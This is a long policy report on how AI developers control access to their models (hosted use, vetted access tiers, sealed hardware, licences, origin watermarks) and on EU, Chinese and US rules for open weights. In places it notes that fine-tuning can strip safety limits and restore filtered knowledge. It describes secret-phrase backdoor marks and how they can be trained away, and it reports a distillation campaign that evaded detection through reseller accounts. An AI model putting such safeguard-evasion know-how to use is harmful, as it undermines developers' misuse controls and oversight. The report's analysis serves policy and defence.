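OpenAI keeps fine-tuned versions of its closed models on its own servers, which gives it more control but leaves customers less sure of continued access. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* page says the company is winding down its fine-tuning platform and no longer accepts new users. According to a notice quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, active customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027, and their models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model. By contrast, a customer who trained an open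 model on Tinker could move the adapter to another host.

### Access for approved users

A developer can reserve its most dangerous capabilities for users it has vetted. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 to look for flaws in important software. By June, they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, once they met its security requirements.

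Anthropic also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools. Two hundred partners can fix software that millions of people use, but they can't check every hospital's own systems. Anthropic chose not to make Mythos Preview generally available because its safeguards against misuse were not yet strong enough.

Anthropic later addressed this by selling one model with two sets of safeguards. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page explains that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 share the same underlying model. Mythos is for vetted organisations, while Fable is more widely available and blocks or limits help in risky areas. On a test of scientific research, Mythos scored 75.3 per cent and Fable 74.6. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened, which suggests that they reduced performance only slightly for ordinary users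 on that test.

OpenAI grants access in tiers through its Daybreak programme. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two of these tiers in August. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some models for defensive work, such as analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red also covers authorised attacks on test systems and includes models specialised in hacking. Individuals must verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key to get Blue. Only organisations can apply for Red, and the strongest specialised model requires separate approval.

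OpenAI forbids customers to resell Daybreak or build it into products for others. For example, a security firm can use Daybreak to test a client's network with permission, but it can't offer the client the model. This restriction makes misuse easier to trace but limits how far the benefits spread. Access can also widen slowly. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would give the full hacking abilities of its Astra model to a small group, including the US government, and later extend them through Daybreak Blue. In November, Blue customers still had only the standard version.

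With approved access, the developer keeps all four powers and can relax the limits on a model because it knows who is using it. Customers give up some privacy in return. Anthropic keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days by default to look for misuse. It is preparing a system that would run automated checks on conversations stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

### Weights inside sealed hardware

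A developer can also let customers run a model on their own premises without letting them read its weights. The developer sends the weights encrypted, and a specially designed chip decrypts them inside protected memory. To get the decryption key, the chip must first prove that it is running the approved software, using a signature based on a secret built into the chip. If the customer has altered that software, the developer withholds the key.

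A hospital could use such a machine without sending patient records to anyone, and could build on the model much as a customer of a hosted model would. It could fine-tune the model only if the approved software allowed that. The developer would still choose who received the model and could include filters in the software. If each key expired after a week, the developer could withdraw the model by not sending a new one. The developer would see how people used the model only if the software reported this, which the hospital might not accept.

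All of this depends on the seal holding, and the customer has the machine and plenty of time to work on it. Researchers have extracted secrets from protected chips by tampering with the hardware. If one customer extracts the weights and publishes them, the developer loses control as completely as if it had published them itself. Splitting a model among contributors also protects against copying, but doesn't require anyone to trust a chip.

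### Gated download and staged publication

With a gated download, people must identify themselves and accept a licence before they receive the weights. They can then do anything their hardware allows. The developer chooses the first recipients and can warn them if it finds a flaw, but the leak of the first LLaMA model shows how quickly others can get a copy.

Staged publication starts with hosted access and may end with open weights. Thinking Machines describes giving access to a limited group of users, then allowing monitored public use, and eventually publishing the weights, with hosted fine-tuning as an intermediate step. Defenders get early access so that they can repair their systems. Vetted safety researchers can examine the weights, and monitoring public use reveals kinds of misuse that the developer didn't expect. The developer controls access until it publishes the weights, so it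 can stop at any stage before that.

Thinking Machines does not say what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next, though it plans to publish more detailed rules. To assess the risk of its open-weight Inkling models, it used its own tests, four outside testers and a version fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that the models would add no material risk beyond that of existing open models.

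Developers also learn little from a hosted stage about how people will behave once the filters are gone. Moonshot AI hosted Kimi K3 before publishing it, and Forkast describes the safeguards on that service as the only barrier to unrestricted use.

### Licences that forbid harmful uses

Once a model is fully published, anyone can download, study and alter it, but the developer can still set legal conditions. BLOOM's Responsible AI License, an early example, forbids uses such as giving medical advice and predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Anyone who passes on the model or an altered version must include the same restrictions.

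Meta's Llama licences also ban listed uses, including work on weapons and cyberattacks. Some of their other conditions protect Meta's business. Llama 2 required companies with more than 700 million users to get a separate licence, according to Dân Việt's *Alibaba thách thức Meta với mô hình AI mã nguồn mở mới*, and Alibaba set the limit at 100 million for its first Qwen models. Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers the weights of its own models, prohibits creating malicious code and disabling safeguards for forbidden purposes. It also makes companies responsible for what their customers do with the model.

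These licences forbid some uses, so they do not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, however much else the developers publish. Supporters say a developer should not have to permit every use to share its work. Critics also argue that broad bans can discourage legitimate work. For example, a defender who writes an attack to test a repair might wonder whether it counts as "malicious code". Someone who combines several models may also have to follow several different lists of banned uses.

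Enforcement is the bigger weakness of licences, because a developer must first learn that someone is misusing the model on their own machine, then identify the person, prove which model they used and persuade a court to act. In 2024, Chinese researchers with military links described an intelligence tool they had built on an early Llama model. Meta said its policy forbade this, but it could not take back their copy.

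A licence can still influence both companies that want to avoid lawsuits and cloud providers that don't want to host illegal services. This makes it more useful against careless commercial uses, such as fully automated hiring decisions, than against someone building a weapon.

### Marks that identify a model's origin

To enforce a licence, a developer may have to show that a product contains its model. Thorbecke recounts in *Why China can’t quit ‘open’ AI* that, after long speculation, the coding company Cursor confirmed in March 2026 that it had built its Composer 2 model partly on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Outsiders could have settled the question earlier if they had known of a reliable mark identifying Kimi K2.5.

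One kind of mark is a harmless backdoor: the developer trains the model to respond to a secret phrase with a secret answer. Imagine five such phrases, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting the right answer from an unrelated model. The chance that it gets all five right, if they are independent, is:

**(1 ÷ 1,000)⁵ = 1 in 10¹⁵**

This mark can survive ordinary fine-tuning because the new training text is unlikely to contain the secret phrases. It may still fade, as Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor did. Anyone who learns a phrase can also train the model to ignore it, so a developer that reveals one in court can't rely on it again. A developer that gates downloads could mark each recipient's copy differently to trace leaks, though recipients who compared their copies might find the marks.

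Another method marks the text a model writes. At each step, the software uses a secret rule to divide the possible tokens into two halves and slightly favours one of them. In 200 tokens of unmarked text, about 100 would come from the favoured half, and the chance of 140 or more is less than one in ten million. This works on a hosted service, but someone with the weights can run the model with software that doesn't apply the rule. Developers can instead train the model to produce the mark without special software, but further training can weaken it.

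Neither kind of mark restores any of the four powers. A mark can help in a lawsuit by showing where a model came from, but it can't show who is running the model or why.

### Distillation from hosted models

Competitors can copy a hosted model's abilities by distillation even if its weights stay secret, and the original developer has no control over the resulting model. Companies often distil their own models to make cheaper ones, but providers of hosted models usually forbid competitors from distilling those models.

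On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later made a separate accusation against operators linked to Alibaba.

| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it sought |
|---|---|---|
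| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies that would pass censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and coordinated use of tools |

Each account averaged only about 700 exchanges, so a simple limit per account would have caught little. Anthropic does not sell access in China and says the companies went through resellers, which replaced accounts as fast as Anthropic closed them. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic identified the campaigns by finding very similar prompts across hundreds of accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

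Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses and technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It has not published these records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. None of the three companies had responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a US House committee. This lends Anthropic's claim some support, although OpenAI also competes with DeepSeek.

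The amounts also varied widely between companies. If an exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, MiniMax would have collected 26 billion tokens, more than half of what the Allen Institute used to post-train Olmo 3. DeepSeek would have collected 0.3 billion, which could help with a particular skill but would hardly account for a whole model.

Anthropic has responded by improving detection, tightening checks on accounts for schools, researchers and startups, and warning other companies. It is also working on ways to make its models' answers less useful for training. The account checks are a drawback for democratisation, since students and small companies are among those who most need easy access.

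### Alibaba withholds a flagship model

Developers can also become more restrictive, but only with new models. In November 2026, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without publishing its weights and promised smaller versions soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Outside developers can build on Qwen4-Max only through Alibaba's service, so the company has all four powers over it.

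Alibaba had been moving in this direction for over a year. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) dates the change to September 2025, when Qwen3-Max became Alibaba's first major model without open weights. In July 2026, the company seemed to reverse course when it promised to publish the weights of Qwen 3.8 Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters (The Indian Express, *Alibaba unveils Qwen 3.8 Max days after Kimi K3*, 2026).

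Safety may have contributed to the decision on Qwen4-Max. Alibaba strengthened the model's security measures after a series of incidents raised concerns about open weights, and Ding and Anderson report that China's draft export rules could restrict the overseas use of "world-leading" models. But Alibaba had begun withholding flagships long before those rules appeared. Jordamøn reports that the company also wants $100 billion a year in cloud revenue within five years. Giving away its best model would make that harder. Thorbecke points out that publishing models brings prestige but doesn't pay for training them.

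The decision does not affect earlier releases. By January 2026, people had made 113,000 variations of Qwen models, and they can keep using them.

### How much control each form keeps

The table is based on the assumption that hosted providers can recognise misuse. It omits distillation, which can produce a model beyond the original developer's control even when the original model's weights never leave the developer's servers.

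| Form of access | Deciding who gets the model | Limiting what it can do | Seeing how people use it | Withdrawing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted fine-tuning, weights stay | Yes | Yes, but customers' training can weaken limits | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted fine-tuning, weights downloaded | Only until download | Only limits in the weights | Training only | No |
| Approved users on hosted models | Yes, with the strictest checks | Yes, with looser limits for approved work | Yes | Yes |
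| Sealed hardware | While the seal holds | While the seal holds | Only if the software reports it | If keys expire and the seal holds |
| Gated download | First recipients only | Only limits in the weights | No | No |
| Staged publication | Until the weights are public | Fully until then, afterwards only limits in the weights | Until the weights are public | Until the weights are public |
| Full publication | No | Only limits in the weights | No | No |

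## Meeting the law when many parties build one model

Governments also regulate how models are shared, and most of their rules are written for models made by a single company. A joint project therefore has to work out which of its members would be responsible to a regulator. The rules differ between the European Union, China and the United States, including in how they treat published weights.

### Who counts as the provider in the European Union

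The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. The provider is the person or organisation that develops a model, or has others develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name, even free of charge. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these terms. They are not binding, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. When several organisations develop a model for a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, but it may be the consortium itself, depending on the case.

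OpenGPT-X had an obvious coordinator, Fraunhofer IAIS. BigScience was never a legal entity, so under today's rules the Commission would probably have turned to Hugging Face, which had the final say. In the earlier example, the startup that published its copy without its partners' agreement might have made itself the provider.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A university that coordinates a project as a favour to its partners could therefore face a large fine. The charter should name the provider, oblige the other partners to supply the information it needs, and set out how they would share a penalty.

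### A run with dozens of contributors

CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* gives the two main thresholds. A model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, audio, images or video. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its provider has further duties.

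Suppose a project trains a model with 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, as Covenant AI did with Covenant-72B.

**4.8 × 10²³ ÷ 10²³ = 4.8 times the first threshold**

**4.8 × 10²³ ÷ 10²⁵ = 0.048, or about a twentieth of the second**

The model is general-purpose but well below the threshold for systemic risk. Splitting the work does not change this, because the classification depends on the total computation used for the model. If 17 machines had shared the work equally, each would have done less than 3 × 10²² FLOP, but their owners could not avoid the rules on the grounds that their own shares were small.

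Covenant AI chose the training text for Covenant-72B, designed the model and released it under its own name, so it would most likely be the provider. At least 70 peers contributed to the model but did none of these things, and they would be more like companies that rent out GPUs.

A network without an organiser would be harder to regulate because it would lack the most obvious party to hold responsible. The Commission might look for whoever uploaded the finished weights or sold access to them, but that could be an anonymous account. Pluralis Research hopes to remove the central organiser from its system.

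Pooled runs could reach the second threshold fairly soon. At the twentyfold yearly growth Epoch AI measured, getting from Covenant-72B to 10²⁵ FLOP would take about a year, though Epoch AI doubts this growth will last. The provider of such a model must protect it against theft, which is hard when every peer gets a complete copy.

### What open-source release exempts

The AI Act relieves providers of some duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use.

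| Duty | Closed model below 10²⁵ FLOP | Open-source model below 10²⁵ FLOP | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
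| Test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No | No | Yes |

Publishing weights is not enough to qualify for the exemption. The guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or that restrict companies with many users, so Llama 2's licence and Alibaba's first Qwen licences do not qualify because of their user limits. Narrow restrictions for safety are acceptable. A developer also loses the exemption if it charges for the model, so a network that keeps its weights private and sells answers would have all the duties of a closed provider.

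The two duties that remain for open-source models both concern data, and they may be the hardest for a joint project to meet. In a design like FlexOlmo's, the organisers never see the text that each owner trains on, but they have to publish a summary of it. They need a contract that requires every owner to describe its data and confirm that it had the right to use that data.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

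Someone who fine-tunes another developer's model can become a provider too. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. For the example run, that would be:

**4.8 × 10²³ ÷ 3 = 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP**

For a model with 72.7 billion parameters, this means training on about 367 billion more tokens. At the speed of the larger Olmo 3 run, the work would cost around $230,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. A law firm that adapts the model to its contracts will train on far fewer tokens. If the modifier can't find out how much computing the original model took to train, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. A modifier that becomes a provider must normally document only its own change, unless the model poses systemic risk.

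The rule spares small developers a lot of paperwork, but it has little to do with how dangerous a modification is. O'Brien and colleagues' simulated attack on filtered models used 305 million tokens, about 0.06 per cent of the 550 billion used in pretraining. Someone who restored dangerous knowledge this way and published the resulting model would be far below the one-third threshold. They might break other laws, but they probably wouldn't have a provider's duties under the AI Act.

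The 10²⁵ threshold matters more for the strongest open models. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Publishing the weights does not exempt a developer that offers such a model in Europe. The developer must assess the risks before release, and it can hardly argue that filters on its own servers will reduce them once people have copies of the weights.

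### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government has taken a different approach, which is to control the export of technology. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), six of the 23 would be banned from export and 17 would require a licence.

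The bans cover AI that generates malicious code and changes it to avoid detection, if it meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also cover models trained on China's "core data", its most sensitive category, and offered as services, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). AI that helps find software flaws would only need a licence. Tencent made much the same distinction between finding flaws and exploiting them when it trained Hy4, but a capable general model may be able to do both.

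A developer would also need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, safety, usage or training efficiency.

Core technology includes weights, important checkpoints, source code and training methods. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10²⁶ FLOP by 20 October, but that four, including Kimi K3, had passed 2 trillion parameters. A developer could design a model to stay just below 2 trillion parameters. The ranking test is much vaguer, because rankings differ and the draft does not specify which ones count.

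In *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), The Straits Times reports that the size and ranking tests apply to models trained on "important data". But Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat training on important data as a separate reason for requiring a licence, which would make the controls much wider.

### What Announcement 48 means for publishing weights

The draft would not ban open weights in general. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) reports the ministry's explanation that developers could get an automatic licence for open-source releases almost immediately after filing. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, so people could keep using Kimi K3's published weights.

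| What a Chinese developer does with a restricted model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Publishes the weights as open source | Automatic licence |
| Lets foreign customers use it through an API or website | Outside the controls on model technology |
| Installs it on its own cloud servers abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| Installs it locally for a customer abroad | Licence required |
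| Develops it jointly using resources abroad | Automatic licence |

An automatic licence can't make a banned export legal. A developer whose model might count as a tool for generating malicious code therefore has good reason to reduce the model's ability to produce such code before publishing it.

The proposed bans and licences are still a draft, but a registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the final list comes into force, exporters of any of the 40 technologies must register before they transfer ownership abroad, license use abroad or pass control to a foreign owner. They must judge for themselves whether a technology is on the list. The requirement covers licensing model weights to foreigners, and the form has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases.

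Registration has not stopped such releases so far. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a state media report that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. In early November, Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which exceeds the draft's parameter limit. These cases suggest the government mainly wants to know about releases before they happen.

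The licence could become stricter later. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) recounts a Reuters report that the ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as banning public release. Releases stay fast only while officials choose to grant the licence automatically, and Akin points out that they have not published all the details.

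The ministries accepted comments until 15 November. Two days later, Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the list as a draft, and no final version appears to have followed by early December.

### American federal and state rules

As of early December 2026, the United States had no general federal requirement to test a model before publishing its weights. CAISI's work with leading companies is voluntary. CAISI can test a published model without the developer's help, as it did with GLM-5.2, but by then anyone can get the weights.

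A bipartisan draft from June would have required more. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it covered companies that had trained the most powerful models and had more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have had to publish safety plans, disclose risk assessment results before each release, and let in independent auditors every six months. The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models.

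A revenue limit protects universities and small companies, but it could also exempt a low-revenue startup that publishes a model as strong as a large company's. Whether a consortium was exempt would depend largely on whether regulators counted the revenue of the coordinator or of all the members.

The draft's sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, later wrote the FRONTIER Act. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. Her version would override only less strict state laws and require more reporting of safety incidents. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and any bill not passed by then must start again.

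The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would promote open models rather than restrict them. It would encourage the use of American open models and require regular public warnings about models from foreign adversaries. Congress has advanced the bill, according to *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that calls the bill's approach a double standard. The warnings could help a company choose a supplier, but they would not subject American models to testing or prevent anyone from using Chinese ones.

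California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. This includes models with published weights, because the law counts letting others copy or modify a model as deploying it. Developers must publish a report when they deploy a new model and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers do not need the state's permission to release a model. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

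The example run of 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP would be far below California's threshold and the computing threshold in China's draft:

**10²⁶ ÷ (4.8 × 10²³) ≈ 208**

A joint project of this size must therefore do more under European law than under either of the others. That would change if the project used Chinese technology already on the list, or if someone ranked its model among the world's best.

### The dispute over export controls

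On 12 June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its hosted models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department had withdrawn the order by 6 July, according to *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from 深圳市商务发展促进中心, a Shenzhen government body.

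The legal basis for the order was uncertain, because a hosted user receives answers but not the model. China's draft excludes this kind of access. If hosted use counted as an export, an international project could need a licence just to let a foreign partner try its own model.

American export rules generally do not cover published technology, partly because everyone can already obtain it. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of some closed models trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or more, but it exempted published weights. A company would have needed permission to send its weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them for the whole world. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May.

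Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are one, because a government can block a shipment of chips but can't stop the spread of a file that people have already copied. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November to close a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. The rule could slow the training of future models, including open ones, without restricting the use of existing weights.

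Just Security accepts that controls may slow a restricted country down, but argues that they can't determine who leads in AI when developers worldwide build on open models. Both claims can be true, because defenders may benefit from a few extra months even if the restricted country eventually catches up.

### Are model weights speech?

An American law requiring a licence to publish weights would also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication.

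Supporters of open weights can point to earlier disputes over encryption. In 1999, a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not require the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing an encryption program's source code. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. Researchers also publish weights to share results and let others examine them.

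Programmers read source code to understand an idea, but nobody can read trillions of weights that way. Most people download weights to run the model. A court might therefore treat a restriction as a rule about what a machine does, which is easier for the government to defend than a rule about what someone may express.

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats the question as unresolved but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. That is sensible, because a law without them might fail in court just when officials needed it. Courts that allowed film licensing in the 1960s required quick decisions and prompt judicial review. A similar deadline for weights would have to leave enough time for worst-case fine-tuning tests, or officials would have to approve models they had not properly examined.

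### Whether to ban or license open weights

The main argument for a licence is that it applies before anyone has a copy of the model. Fines and lawsuits come later, when the developer can no longer withdraw it. A licensing body could also compare releases over time and notice when many small increases in risk have added up to a large one.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release based on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. A developer could publish a weak model freely, give a stronger one to selected users and keep the most dangerous one on its own servers. Tiers fit the evidence better than a single rule for all open-weight models, since a small language model and Kimi K3 have little in common except that both can be downloaded. But someone has to set the boundaries between tiers, and the tests for doing so are still unreliable.

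Opponents of such rules worry about who would benefit from them. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that American rules that penalise open weights would favour closed models at home and leave leadership in open ones to other countries. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government favouring one kind of model is a greater danger than the models themselves. Cato's argument is persuasive for ordinary software and weak models, but less so for a model that could help a beginner make a pathogen, because more competition would not undo the harm.

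A restriction also has to work. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* raises the question of whether limiting access to one provider controls a capability or only determines who can get it easily. For hacking, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months, which suggests that limiting access delays a capability but doesn't contain it.

Enforcement would affect legitimate users most. The American government could order Hugging Face to remove a Chinese model and forbid cloud companies to run it. That would stop most American businesses from using a model as large as Kimi K3, but it would not stop a foreign intelligence service with its own servers or a criminal running a smaller model on a private machine. Anthropic similarly argues that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese military, which no rule on open weights would cover.

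A licence required before publication would be easier to enforce than a ban on use, but only against developers within the government's reach. An American licence alone would miss the strongest open models, which are Chinese. If China and the United States both required serious tests before release, the tests would cover most leading open-weight developers. China's government could add such tests under its draft, though the draft currently gives open-source releases an automatic licence.

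### Countries that rely on foreign models

Many governments start from an open model when they build their own. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by one of the compilers of an index of national AI projects, counts 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty of them are language models, and the developers of 40 of those disclose how they build them.

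| How the project builds its model | Projects |
|---|---|
| On an existing open-weight model | 19 |
| From scratch | 17 |
| Both | 4 |

More than half of the 40 therefore depend at least partly on someone else's weights. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* argues that open models protect countries from a foreign government that could switch off a hosted service overnight. Anthropic's shutdown in June showed that this can happen even to customers who have done nothing wrong.

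But keeping a copy of a model protects a country only against losing that model. In October, CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* described Announcement 48 as a possible shift away from China's long support for open-weight models. If China stopped releasing them, a national project built on Qwen could keep running and fine-tuning its copy, but it would not get the next base model, and its own model would gradually fall behind. CFG's *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that Europe would only exchange one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese models uncritically.

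Access could also become a diplomatic favour. According to Xie and Huang, China has promised easier technology exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* reports that 29 countries established the organisation in July, with its headquarters in Shanghai. A government that relied on Chinese models might then hesitate to leave the organisation or criticise its supplier.

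An American ban could have similar effects abroad. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over its own technology. If Hugging Face had to remove a model, developers in countries where it remained legal would lose their usual source, and American cloud companies might stop running it for them. To avoid this, governments can keep complete copies of models on their own servers, with the code and licences needed to use them.

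Copies would not give these countries new models, and most can't afford to pretrain one alone. They could pay for a base model together, as the Swiss institutions did on a smaller scale with Apertus, and keep full copies in several countries so that no single government could cut off the rest.
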